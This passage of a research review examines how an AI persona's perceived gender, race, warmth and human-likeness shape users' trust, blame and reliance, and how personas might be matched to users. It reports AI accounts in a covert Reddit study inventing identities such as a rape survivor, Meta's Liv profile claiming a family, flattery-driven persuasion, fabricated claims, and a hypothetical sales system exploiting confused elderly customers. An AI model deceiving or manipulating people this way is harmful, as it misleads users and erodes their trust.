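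A stereotype about competence could have the opposite effect. Matsui and Koike cite an experiment in which people who had lost a game blamed a partner more when it seemed less able to plan and control its actions. If a persona's perceived race or gender makes it seem less capable, users who can't tell what went wrong may assume the AI made the mistake. Matsui and Koike did not vary race or gender, so their study cannot show which effect is stronger.

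### Are male and female chatbots forgiven differently?

Few experiments have compared how people react to the same mistake by a male and a female AI. The closest is Law's second robot experiment, which found no effect of gender on trust. If people had forgiven one gender more readily, the gap in trust between the two robots should have been larger when they performed badly than when they performed well. But with about 105 people for each combination of gender and performance, the experiment could reliably detect such an increase only if it was at least 0.55 standard deviations.

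The job also matters. In Hu's scenarios, people's opinion of a hotel robot fell further after a failure if the robot matched the stereotype for its job. On this evidence, a company can't make its chatbot's mistakes more forgivable just by choosing a male or female voice.

Some evidence suggests that people are more forgiving when an AI seems human. Matsui and Koike cite research showing that users lose more trust in a computer than in a person after a mistake, and that giving a system a virtual character can reduce their disappointment. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025) describes an interview study with white-collar workers in Switzerland, who used an earlier version of the virtual office with Johan and Johanna. Participants tended to be tolerant when the human-like assistant misunderstood an instruction. One said that a face made it feel more like a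 co-worker, whereas the desk robot was "more of a tool".

The same realism could also make reactions worse. Some participants were especially disappointed when a very human-looking assistant was slow or inaccurate, and others found its appearance unsettling. The interview study did not compare reactions to Johan and Johanna. But if people are more tolerant of assistants that seem human, they should have been less tolerant of Johanna, because participants in the later experiment found Johanna less human-like. Researchers could test this by having both assistants make the same mistake halfway through a task, then measuring how much trust and pay each loses.

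### Abuse, interruptions and dehumanising comments

The legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa, in *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, argues that feminine voice assistants present women as servile and submissive. She says the default voices make it seem normal to order women about and risk inviting abuse. InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* repeats a figure from Vijeyarasa's essay, that "up to 50%" of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive.

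"Up to" means the figure is the highest value in a range, and a typical value could be far lower. The figure is also poor evidence about gender because it covers machines in general, so it doesn't show whether people abuse female personas more than male ones. Even a count of insults to each kind of assistant could mislead. Suppose that 80% of conversations are with female-voiced assistants, and that users are abusive in 5% of conversations whatever the voice. Female-voiced assistants would receive 80% of the abuse, even though their gender provoked none of it. To show that gender matters, researchers would have to assign voices at random and compare the rates of abuse.

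Gaskell, in *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?*, discusses work by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who point out that men interrupt women more often than they interrupt other men. Men also seem more likely to interrupt virtual assistants with a female persona. Interrupting is much milder than abuse, and it is often the only way to stop a voice assistant that has misunderstood a request. But if men interrupt a female persona more than a male one when both give the same answers, misunderstood requests can't explain the difference.

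Vijeyarasa's larger worry is that people will carry these habits over to real women. This is plausible, but the effects of a female persona on women are not all bad. Gaskell mentions research from Cornell University in which women were more likely to speak up in meetings when the AI assistant was female than when it was male.

Human-like features do not always make people ruder. In the Swiss interview study, participants often greeted Johan or Johanna and said "please" and "thank you", while they gave the desk robot blunt commands. But they knew that researchers were studying them, and people who insult a voice assistant usually do so at home. Ordinary users' conversations would be a better source, if a company would share them and could protect users' privacy.

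People can treat an AI selfishly without being hostile to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, people exploited female-labelled AI partners more often than male-labelled ones, largely because they expected the female-labelled partners to cooperate. People who take advantage of an agreeable partner may have quite different motives from people who shout at a voice assistant, and changing the AI's voice might affect only one of these groups.

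The evidence on race comes from public comments on human-like robots. Strait and colleagues (2018) found that these comments were more often dehumanising when the robot looked Black or Asian than when it looked white. Calling a robot a soulless machine is accurate as well as dismissive, but it is equally accurate for every robot, so accuracy can't explain the difference. However, the robots may have differed in more than their apparent race. A robot that moved more stiffly or had a less realistic face would have attracted more of these remarks regardless of its apparent race.

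Lau's participants, by contrast, rated Black avatars slightly higher than white ones. Paid participants in a university study have reasons to seem fair, while people who comment in public have chosen to react and may be anonymous. The most hostile people are also more likely to leave a comment than to spend 20 minutes on a survey about job interviews. A persona could therefore do well in a company's user tests and still attract racist abuse after its release.

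### When blame stops at the persona

Applicants who are rejected after an automated interview and suspect that the avatar was prejudiced may overlook the people behind it, because the avatar's is the only face they saw. The employer chose to automate the interview and decided what to look for. Another company designed the avatar, and often a third trained the language model. In Lau's study, for example, the avatars came from HeyGen and the language model from OpenAI.

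Lau's own questionnaire shows how easily this can happen. It asked participants whether their ethnicity had influenced the outcome and how the AI interviewer treated them, but gave them no way to blame the employer. The researchers had written the rejection before any interview took place, so the avatar's apparent race did not affect it. In real hiring, the software might be biased against some applicants, but the avatar's face would not indicate which ones.

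A persona may also encourage people to treat an AI as responsible for its own decisions. Matsui and Koike cite work by Kim and Hinds, who found that after a failure, people held a robot more responsible if it had started work by itself than if it had waited for a command. A name and a job title may similarly suggest independence. In *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), O'Donnell describes research on managers by Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, and warns that selling AI agents as digital employees may make workers more likely to shift accountability onto them. Staff can easily blame an agent called "Alex" for wrong figures, but nobody can sue it or recover money from it. Someone still has to compensate the customer, and that will be harder if everyone in the office regards the error as Alex's.

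Vijeyarasa proposes legal duties for the companies that make AI assistants, since their employees choose how an assistant sounds and behaves. These duties would include assessing gendered harms in advance and showing that the company had minimised them, and companies that failed would face penalties.

There is little direct evidence that giving an AI a persona reduces blame for the company behind it. A persona could even increase that blame, if an avatar that seems prejudiced leads applicants to complain and a regulator to investigate. Researchers could test the effect by describing the same costly error by an AI system, with a name and face in one version and without them in the other, and asking people to divide 100 points of responsibility between the AI, the company and the user. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 390 people per version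 to reliably detect a 5-point drop in the company's share.

Companies could also reduce complaints without treating anyone more fairly. Lau and colleagues recommend testing avatars with applicants before release and perhaps letting applicants choose their interviewer. In their experiment, people who shared both traits with the avatar rated the outcome about 0.3 points fairer than those who shared one, though all had received the same rejection. They also recommend explaining to applicants why they were turned down and what they could do differently next time, which would help applicants more. Applicants could then question the employer's reasons, whichever avatar they saw.

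## How a persona affects people who check an AI's work

An employer may require a member of staff to approve an AI's recommendation to reject an applicant. An insurer may ask a claims handler to check an AI's recommendations about which claims to pay. The handler can err by accepting a wrong recommendation or by overriding a right one. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) call the first mistake overreliance and the second underreliance.

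### How a cue could change each mistake

A handler who finds an adviser credible needs less evidence before accepting its recommendations. If an older male voice sounds more expert on insurance than a younger female one, the handler may accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong. Liking the persona could have the same effect, because it can feel rude to contradict a pleasant colleague, even an artificial one. If the persona seems to have authority, overriding it may feel like disobedience, and the handler might accept a recommendation they still think is wrong.

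An AI's voice or face gives the person reviewing its work no information about which recommendations are wrong. If the persona only makes reviewers more willing to accept recommendations, they will accept more wrong ones and reject fewer right ones. But reviewers who trust the persona may also stop opening the relevant files. That would make it harder for them to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so they could accept more wrong ones without rejecting fewer right ones.

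Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgments, separates these two changes. It measures how well a reviewer tells right from wrong as

d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If a persona only makes reviewers more willing to accept, d′ stays the same. If it makes them check less carefully, d′ falls.

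### When more trust does harm

Suppose the insurer's AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and that a more trusted persona changes the handler's decisions as follows:

| | Less trusted persona | More trusted persona |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 95 of 950 (10%) | 57 of 950 (6%) |
| Total mistakes | 115 | 82 |

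The handler tells correct recommendations from incorrect ones about as well with either persona (d′ is 1.53 with the first and 1.55 with the second), but is more willing to accept recommendations from the second. With the second persona, the handler accepts five more incorrect recommendations and rejects 38 fewer correct ones. The change therefore loses the insurer money only if the average accepted error costs more than 38/5 = 7.6 times as much as a needless rejection. If a needless rejection wastes £20 of staff time, that threshold is £152, and a wrongly paid claim could easily cost more.

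The break-even point depends heavily on how accurate the AI is:

break-even ratio = (right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (fall in rejection rate ÷ rise in acceptance rate)

In the example, this is 19 × (4 ÷ 10) = 7.6. If the handler's behaviour changed in the same way, the result would be 3.6 with one recommendation in ten wrong and 39.6 with one in a hundred wrong. Extra trust is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when the AI is more accurate.

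An insurer that employs a handler to check recommendations presumably thinks errors are expensive. Without the handler, all 50 errors would pass and no good recommendations would be lost. With the less trusted persona, the handler stops 30 errors but rejects 95 good recommendations. Employing the handler is then worthwhile only if an error costs at least 3.2 times as much as a needless rejection, even before counting the handler's salary. Some insurers with good reason to employ a handler would still gain from the more trusted persona, but those with the most expensive errors would lose.

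The result also depends on how the persona affects the handler. If it made the handler check less carefully, so that they accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and still rejected 10% of the right ones, five more errors would pass and the insurer would gain only the time saved.

### Warm chatbots that were wrong half the time

The experiment closest to this situation varied a chatbot's warmth, not its perceived gender, race or age. Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primates were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants saw the chatbot's answers, three of them right and three wrong, and could also search the web or consult another AI. Half had a neutral chatbot. The rest had one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language.

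Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = 0.030), and the researchers concluded that warmth increases overreliance. But participants also tended to agree more with the warm chatbot's right answers (p = 0.057). Warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing) by about 2.1 for wrong answers and a similar 1.9 for right ones. So warmth, if it has an effect, seems to make people more willing to agree in general. This is uncertain because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

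If the claims handler's odds changed by the same factors, the handler would accept about 58% of wrong recommendations instead of 40%, and reject about 5% of right ones instead of 10%. That would mean accepting around nine more wrong recommendations and rejecting around 43 fewer right ones, which would lower the break-even ratio from 7.6 to about 4.9. These estimates are rough because people may treat a chatbot that is wrong half the time differently from one that is usually right.

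Warmth did not appear to make people check less. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, and they agreed more with both right and wrong answers. An employer might therefore prevent more errors by identifying reviewers who never check than by changing the persona.

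*Personalized to Persuade*, by the same three researchers, gives another reason to doubt that warmth reliably increases an AI's influence. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city's flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not mention the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

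The neutral assistant that made no personal references reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, and adding only personal references had a similar effect. But an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Decisions differed less across versions, with 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejecting it after talking to the assistant.

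The scenario had no correct answer, so these participants may have been right to change their minds. The experiment could also have missed a change that matters to an employer, such as the 10-percentage-point rise in the claims handler's acceptance of wrong recommendations. About 285 people had first approved the budget, so comparing warm and neutral assistants could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 16 points in how many switched.

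### Human-like advisers and the sense of risk

Reviewers who think a recommendation is safe have less reason to check it. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied perceived risk among 1,256 people who asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, was named either David or "bot" with a number, and wrote in either a friendly or a machine-like style. Participants then rated how human-like the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky following its recommendation would be.

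None of the three features significantly affected trust, although the experiment could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.16 standard deviations between two versions of a feature, such as the human name and the bot's number. Friendly writing made the adviser seem slightly more human-like, but the name did not.

Participants who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, and those who trusted its competence more thought the investment less risky. Reani and colleagues conclude that human-likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing trust, especially among people who know little about finance. For each extra point of human-likeness on a seven-point scale, this effect lowered perceived risk by 0.093 points among those people and by 0.060 points among people who knew more.

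Among knowledgeable participants, human-likeness also had a direct link with higher perceived risk (0.161 points), which outweighed the indirect link. Across the whole sample, people who found the adviser more human-like thought the investment slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10). The results therefore don't support a general warning that human-like advisers make investments seem safe.

The link between human-likeness and trust may not be causal. The adviser's design explained less than 2% of the variation in how human-like it seemed. Most of the rest probably came from differences between participants, and someone who likes chatbots may rate them as both more human-like and more trustworthy. Nobody had to accept or reject the advice, so the experiment did not measure how often people accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

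A survey of 277 voice assistant users has the same weakness. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas, who led the work, suggests that people use their feelings as a shortcut when they can't inspect the technology. But people who worry little about security may enjoy these devices more. The survey also asked about the security of the device, and worrying about that is different from doubting a particular answer.

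### Overriding a robot coach

Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, come closer to testing felt authority. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, with feedback from a coach. They could take a test whenever they felt ready, and their on-screen scores suggested they would pass. But the first four times they tried to move on, the coach told them to keep practising, so they had to choose between the coach's advice and the scores that contradicted it.

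The 60 civilians in the first study continued for about 22 minutes with a human coach and about 10 minutes with either the humanoid Nao or a modified Roomba. In the second study, 91 US Air Force cadets continued for about 28 minutes with a human and 8 to 11 minutes with a robot. One of the robots, Baxter, was about six feet tall. The robots' form made no significant difference, but with 21 to 27 cadets per robot, the second study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

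All the robots were called Alex and used the same synthetic voice, which sounded more female than male. The studies therefore tested differences in body shape and size, and can't show whether people would have overridden a robot more readily if its voice had suggested another gender or age.

### Dialect, gender and age

The nearest evidence on cues that suggest race comes from *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), a study of 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could use a suggestion from a language model or work out the answer themselves. The suggestions were in African American English for one video and standard American English for the other.

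Participants used the suggestions in standard English slightly more often (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations) and trusted that model more (0.19), the opposite of what similarity attraction predicts. Some participants wrote that the other model's dialect sounded unnatural or mocking, so they may have objected to software imitating Black speech rather than distrusted an adviser for sounding Black. The researchers measured how often people accepted suggestions overall, not how often they accepted wrong ones or rejected right ones. All the participants were Black, so the study can't show how White reviewers would respond.

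People who see AI as White tend to trust its recommendations more, while Mahmood and Huang's participants followed dark-skinned avatars slightly more. Neither result shows which mistakes a reviewer would make more or less often.

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes a text-only experiment with 1,157 people. An AI manager labelled as female, male or neither decided whether to select each participant as the best player. The label had no significant effect on how fair, competent or trustworthy participants thought the manager was, but being selected had a clear effect. These participants were judging an AI that had just evaluated them, whereas a reviewer usually has no personal stake in the AI's decision.

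The diabetes advisers in Pak and colleagues' study differed in age and gender but always gave correct advice, so participants had no errors to catch. To measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, researchers would need to give them the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations from different personas and record every decision.

### What an employer could change

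The simplest remedy is to hide the persona from the reviewer. An insurer's customers could talk to a friendly assistant with a name and a voice, while the claims handler saw only a case number, the recommendation and the reasons for it. This would cost little. The experiment with AI managers gives the idea some support, because a gender label in plain text made no detectable difference, while the same research concluded that a human-like appearance affects how people evaluate gendered AI managers.

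Plain text alone may not be enough to remove a persona's influence, because the warm chatbot and the model that used African American English both communicated in text. An employer would also need to standardise the wording. A neutral style would not prevent overreliance either, since the neutral assistant in the flood-barrier experiment changed more than half of the approvers' decisions.

The employer could also remove the conversation and show reviewers only the AI's recommendation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that talking with a language model changed people's answers much more often than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A". Successful persuasion was most strongly associated with flattery, which a bare recommendation leaves out. But people who saw only hints were no more likely to follow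 true ones than false ones. Hiding the AI's reasons could therefore lead reviewers to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones, and leave them with less to check.

There is stronger evidence that feedback helps people tell good advice from bad. In the same four experiments, participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The questions were so hard that students in a pilot study got only 47% right with two options to choose from. An experienced claims handler should notice more errors without feedback, but may wait months to learn whether a decision was correct.

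Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with a second AI, because participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. But participants were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than they usually did. The people who consulted a second AI may have been better at the task anyway, so telling every reviewer to consult one might not help.

Reani and colleagues recommend showing the evidence and uncertainty behind each recommendation, and using a friendly tone only when both are shown. They did not test this design, and evidence that only looks rigorous could also lead people to accept more wrong recommendations.

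An employer could test any of these changes on its own reviewers, but the test would be slow if it relied on ordinary work. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the acceptance of wrong recommendations takes about 385 wrong recommendations per persona. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the employer would need 7,700 cases per persona, and more if a few reviewers handle most of them. It could get a result sooner by adding cases with known answers, including deliberate errors, and it could stop any wrong decision before it took effect. Reviewers could then learn the correct answer straight away.

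## Matching a persona to its user, false identities and manipulation

A company that can test personas on its staff can also test them on its customers and give each customer the one that works best. That persona doesn't have to resemble the customer. If men give more to a robot with a female voice, as the museum donations tentatively suggest, a female voice would be the better choice when asking men for donations.

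### How software could choose a persona

The software would first infer the user's traits. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an experiment on Reddit, a language model guessed a person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The software could also use speech. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun needs less than ten seconds of audio to analyse a voice.

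The software would then pick a voice, name or biography and record whether the user buys, agrees or keeps talking. It would use the result to update its estimate of what works on similar people. To keep learning, it could give most users the persona with the best record so far and the rest a random one.

Suppose a company makes sales calls to equal numbers of men and women. Men buy 11% of the time from a female voice and 10% of the time from a male one, and the rates are reversed for women. Using either voice for everyone sells to 10.5% of customers, and perfect matching sells to 11%. If the software guesses gender correctly 80% of the time, matching sells to 10.8%, or three more sales per thousand calls than using one voice. To detect the one-point difference among men reliably, the company would need to call about 14,700 men with each voice, and as many women. If one voice worked best on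 everybody, guessing customers' traits would add nothing.

Software can match a persona to a user without anyone intending it. A system optimized only to raise sales might learn that confused elderly customers agree most readily with a voice like a grandchild's, and start using one before any employee notices.

### Counselling chatbots of the user's own race

Some clients want a therapist of their own race, and many cannot find one. According to figures cited in *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021), 14% of American therapists are not White, compared with 38% of the population. A chatbot can have any face, so Liao tested whether "racial mirroring", matching the chatbot's apparent race to the user's, would help.

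The first results came from Liao, He and He (2020), in *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*. They randomly assigned 212 people to a chatbot of their own race, one of another race, or a control group. They concluded that matching the chatbot's race to the user's influenced how close people felt to the chatbot, how satisfied they were, how comfortable they felt confiding in it and whether they wanted to continue.

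Liao's dissertation extended the work to 406 Americans (165 White, 93 Black, 77 Latino and 71 Asian). The first 217 responses date from August 2019, before the earlier paper appeared, so the two analyses probably share many participants and do not count as independent evidence. Eight personas had a photograph and a name, such as Molly, Darnell or Camila, and the ninth was a cartoon-like robot called Robbie. All nine used the same script to ask people about their biggest challenge, their feelings, their goal and one step they could take.

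| Average rating (scales differ) | Same race | Different race | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alliance, all participants | 3.49 | 3.36 | 3.44 |
| Closeness, all participants | 3.47 | 3.26 | 3.19 |
| Satisfaction, White participants | 3.48 | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| Comfort with confiding, White participants | 3.78 | 3.93 | 3.90 |

Working alliance is the sense that client and therapist are working together towards agreed goals. In one of Liao's analyses, same-race personas did significantly better than different-race ones on working alliance and closeness. A second analysis used different adjustments and a different set of outcomes, which still included closeness, and found no significant differences across the whole sample. The closeness result therefore depends on the choice of adjustments, which makes it weak support for matching.

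Liao then analyzed each racial group separately and found effects only among White participants. Appiah and Elias found the opposite on a website, where Black users cared about a character's race and White users did not. Liao's statistics for White participants imply a group of more than 216 people, but only 165 participants were White. Liao also reports a significant difference in this group's willingness to recommend the chatbot, with averages of 61.7 for same-race personas and 60.1 for different-race ones. Each average has a standard error of about 1.3, so chance could easily produce that gap.

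The results for other groups were inconclusive. With about 31 Black participants in each of the three conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. When Liao let people choose a persona, every group favoured its own race, Black participants most strongly. But people can prefer a persona without benefiting more from talking to it.

Contrary to the case for matching, White participants felt less comfortable confiding in a persona of their own race than in one of another race or in Robbie, the robot. Liao suggests that they worried more about how their own group would judge them. Robbie did about as well as the same-race personas on most measures, so a designer worried about a mismatch could leave out the human face.

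Race also only roughly predicted which personas people felt close to. One Asian man said in an interview that he felt an immediate connection with Darnell, the Black male persona, because both belonged to a minority, but software that matched users by racial category would have given him a different persona.

### A tailored chatbot for breast cancer screening

Doctors tend to diagnose breast cancer at a later stage in Black women in the United States than in White women, and a larger share of Black women die of it. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) worked with a Black breast cancer survivors' organisation to develop a chatbot to encourage screening. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, they tested it on 494 Black women aged 40 to 74.

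Four versions of the chatbot showed a Black woman called Ebony, who was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and wrote either politely or directly. The control version gave the same facts without a name, face or first-person language. Participants watched an animation of the chatbot's opening messages, then rated how much they trusted it and how likely they were to use it to book a mammogram.

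The five versions did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.29) or intention to use (p = 0.07). The polite doctor had the highest average trust rating, 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for the control (p = 0.04). This was the only favourable result among four comparisons with the control. The control also lacked any greeting or warmth, and some women called it cold. Langevin and colleagues cannot tell whether the polite doctor's small advantage came from her race, job or manners.

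The trial also doesn't test matching, because no version had a White or Asian persona, but it does show how women reacted to an attempt at it. Many liked seeing a Black woman, and one in the control group asked for a Black avatar. But 16 women objected to the name Ebony as stereotypical, patronising or offensive, and 11 of them had seen it with the title "Dr". A member of the survivors' organisation had picked the picture, and a Black woman in an earlier focus group had suggested the name, so consulting the intended users did not prevent the problem.

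Several women also disliked the survivor's story that a mammogram had saved her life. One wrote, "She is just a chatbot." The story seems to have affected intentions more than trust. The doctor and the survivor scored almost the same on trust (3.71 and 3.68), but women were more likely to say they would use the doctor (3.72 and 3.48). Both identities were false, but perhaps women took the title as a description of the chatbot's job and the cancer as a claim about its life.

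### Personalities and voices like the user's own

Matching an AI's personality to its user's depends on users hearing the personality that the designer chose. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) made four synthetic voices from recordings of two men and two women, one introvert and one extrovert of each gender. Each of 388 students heard two voices of the same gender read a text about burnout and rated how extroverted each voice seemed. Students could tell the introverted and extroverted voices apart when they were female but not when they were male, possibly because the introverted man had a southern American accent.

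Students also tended to hear their own personality in the first voice, which the researchers call synchrony. The correlation between students' own extroversion and their ratings of the voice was 0.12, so their extroversion explained only about 1.5% of the variation in ratings. Hackney and colleagues attribute the effect to men, whose correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.03 for women. But the difference between those correlations is not statistically significant, and only 102 women took part. The experiment did not measure trust or persuasion. It suggests that people assume a voice is somewhat like them when they know little about it, which would reduce the benefit of matching the voice to the user.

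Hyun's research is the best evidence for matching. She studied timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. In more than 7,000 business pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank*, entrepreneurs asking for money did better when they sounded more like the investor. She could not record the backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so she compared speakers' voices with the average. Across more than 2,000 campaigns, those with a speaker closer to the average did better. In four experiments with advertisements, people placed more trust in voices similar to their own.

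The television and Kickstarter results are correlations. People who sound alike may share a region or social background, and investors may respond to that. The experiments are less open to this objection. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun says that the effect remained after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch, and that similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to judge the speaker.

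The online experiments that Scimex described also found that people trust an AI voice more when it resembles their own, but they found no benefit from an average voice. The evidence for resemblance is therefore more consistent than the evidence for averageness. Vocal resemblance is also different from a demographic match, since two women of the same age and race can have very different timbres. A company could therefore copy a customer's voice without guessing her gender. None of the synthetic voices in Hyun's experiments sounded exactly like the listener, and she expects that people might find it creepy to hear a closer copy or to discover that a company had made one on purpose.

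The experiments provide little evidence that matching a persona's race or gender to the user's has much effect. In the simulated job interviews, too, applicants trusted an interviewer of their own race no more than one of another race.

### Resemblance and false experience

A chatbot can match its user's style by writing politely, using Urdu or speaking with a similar timbre without telling the user anything untrue. But if it says "I had breast cancer", it makes a false statement and offers it as a reason to follow its advice. Names and photographs fall between these cases because they suggest that the chatbot has a personal history without describing one.

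Meta crossed this line with an AI profile called Liv. Its Instagram page labelled it an AI managed by Meta, but the biography read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Meta had launched Liv and similar profiles in 2023, but few people noticed them until January 2025, when the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah published parts of a conversation with Liv. Liv told Attiah that none of its creators were Black, but this is poor evidence about Meta's staff because a language model can invent such details. Meta deleted the profiles within days and said it was fixing a bug that stopped people from blocking them.

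Attiah also reported that Liv described a Black family background to her and an Italian American one to a white friend. If the model was adapting its life story to each user, it was matching its persona to them without a separate system for choosing personas. But two conversations aren't enough to establish this, because the model may have been inconsistent. The label kept users from believing that Liv was human, but Liv's claim to have children was still false.

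### False identities on Reddit

The Reddit experiment combined matching with invented personal experience, and it did not label its AI accounts. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran these accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum of almost four million people. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

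Software screened out posts that required recent knowledge and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the community-aligned condition, a model trained on past comments that had won deltas wrote in the forum's usual style. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and another model picked the best by comparing them in pairs. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content. The account usually replied after about 15 minutes.

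Some accounts used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote, "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape", and described being targeted at 15. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In their review, the researchers evidently did not treat a false identity as harmful.

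The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and dropped those that their authors or others later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Knowing who the poster was added about one percentage point. If the three groups were equal in size, the true effect could range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of nearly 10, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. Imitating the community's style appears to have made comments less persuasive, but that condition also used a different model, which may have produced weaker arguments.

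The gap between AI and human comments is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to write replies, and ordinary members did not choose the best of 16 drafts as the AI system did. The researchers also discarded more than half of the posts, including those that had been deleted. If people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the AI's success rate. A delta records that someone publicly conceded a point, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later.

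The data cannot show whether the false identities worked, because the researchers never compared the same argument with and without one. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes how the accounts used identity and authority in 1,532 of the comments, but this analysis cannot isolate the effect of the false identities. The models may have invented a survivor or a Black man mainly on topics where personal stories persuade, and the selecting model may have favoured replies that contained such stories.

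The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators said that a University of Zurich ethics commission had formally warned the principal investigator. The commission judged the risks minimal and the findings important, and thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

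The University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* notes that the ethics board had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers then went beyond what it had approved. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, before the experiment, the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and obey Reddit's rules. The researchers did neither. Their university later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible.

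The researchers argued that telling people would have made the study impossible. This is a fair point about disclosing the AI in advance, since people who expect a machine may argue differently, but it doesn't justify the invented rape. A chatbot can argue about sexual violence without claiming to have suffered it, and the researchers could have instructed the models never to claim a personal history. The commission's view of the risks also seems too narrow. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed out that forum members may now doubt whether they are talking to people. That harm would not appear as trauma in any one participant.

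The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the work "improper and highly unethical".

### How much a persona adds to persuasion

The small effect of personalisation on Reddit is consistent with two larger studies, published in *Science* and *Nature* and described by Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Chatbots in these studies persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it fabricated, rather than by tailoring their arguments.

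*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the user added less than one percentage point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

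These researchers tailored the AI's arguments but not its apparent identity, so their results do not directly measure the effect of a persona. Busby's phone calls did, and the voice's gender had no overall effect. Together, these results suggest that someone who wants to change political opinions with AI would gain far more from training the AI better and having it make more factual claims, true or false, than from matching its persona to the user.

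A false biography may be more powerful than a face because it combines a demographic cue with fabricated evidence. If an AI writes "I work at a shelter, and I have seen this happen," readers can't check the claim and may hesitate to challenge it. No experiment has measured how much this fabricated evidence adds.

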